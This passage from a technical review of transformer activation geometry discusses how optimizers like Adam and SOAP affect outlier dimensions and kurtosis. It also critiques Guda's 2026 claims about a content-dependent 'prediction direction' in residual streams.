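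Adam's scaling of separate weights can directly change the spectrum of an update. For example, a 2 × 2 gradient with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values of 3 and 0.1, but the singular values of Adam's first step are equal. This contradicts the claim in *Spectral Lens* (2026) that such scaling "does not redistribute mass between singular directions at all".

He et al. had already measured how similar tokens are to each other, which is related to the eigenvalues of M. If all token vectors have the same length, the mean squared cosine similarity between tokens equals the sum of the squared eigenvalue shares of M. For the first two rows of the table with c = 50, that sum is about 0.44, and for the last row it is 0.0008. Their SOAP models had more similar tokens than their Adam models but much lower kurtosis. This suggests that SOAP removed the alignment with the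 axes and left large components in other directions. It is the best available evidence that training can produce large components without aligning them with the axes, although it comes from small models.

No study described here reports both kurtosis and the full spectrum for language models trained to the same loss with different optimizers. Park and colleagues' Adam and Outlier-Safe models would suit such a comparison. One could then test whether a large component is useful by removing the leading direction v from the low-kurtosis model, replacing each activation x with x − (v·x)v. If the loss rose as sharply as it did when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers, the component would be useful even though it is not aligned with a coordinate axis.

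### Special directions that depend on the content

Some directions matter because of what the model is predicting. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the row of the output matrix for the token the model predicts next. Unlike an outlier dimension, this "prediction direction" changes with the text. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the prediction direction rotates too, so its existence doesn't break the rotation symmetry, and we don't need the optimizer to explain it.

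Guda removed this direction from the activations of 18 open models and sorted the remaining directions by how much the activations varied along them across prompts. On short questions, the most variable group had an effective dimension of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models. This showed no clear trend across widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda then scrambled groups of directions while these models wrote text. Scrambling the most variable group changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group changed the text after about six tokens on average, and scrambling 12 random directions changed it after about 23.

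In an August 2026 post on LessWrong, Guda argues that this ordering should be called privileged. The evidence that the prediction direction has a special role is weak. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, which Guda finds striking, but a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically lies about 89 degrees from any given axis and 87 degrees from the space spanned by ten axes. The prediction direction is therefore about as close to perpendicular as a random direction would be, or slightly less so.

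The scrambling results also have a simpler explanation. Rotating activations within a group of directions changes them more when that group contains more of their length, so scrambling high-variance directions should alter the output sooner than scrambling random ones. A fair control would change the activations by the same amount. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that nobody has repeated the geometric analysis with another token's direction in place of the predicted token's. Without that comparison, the results can't show that the prediction direction itself organizes the residual stream.
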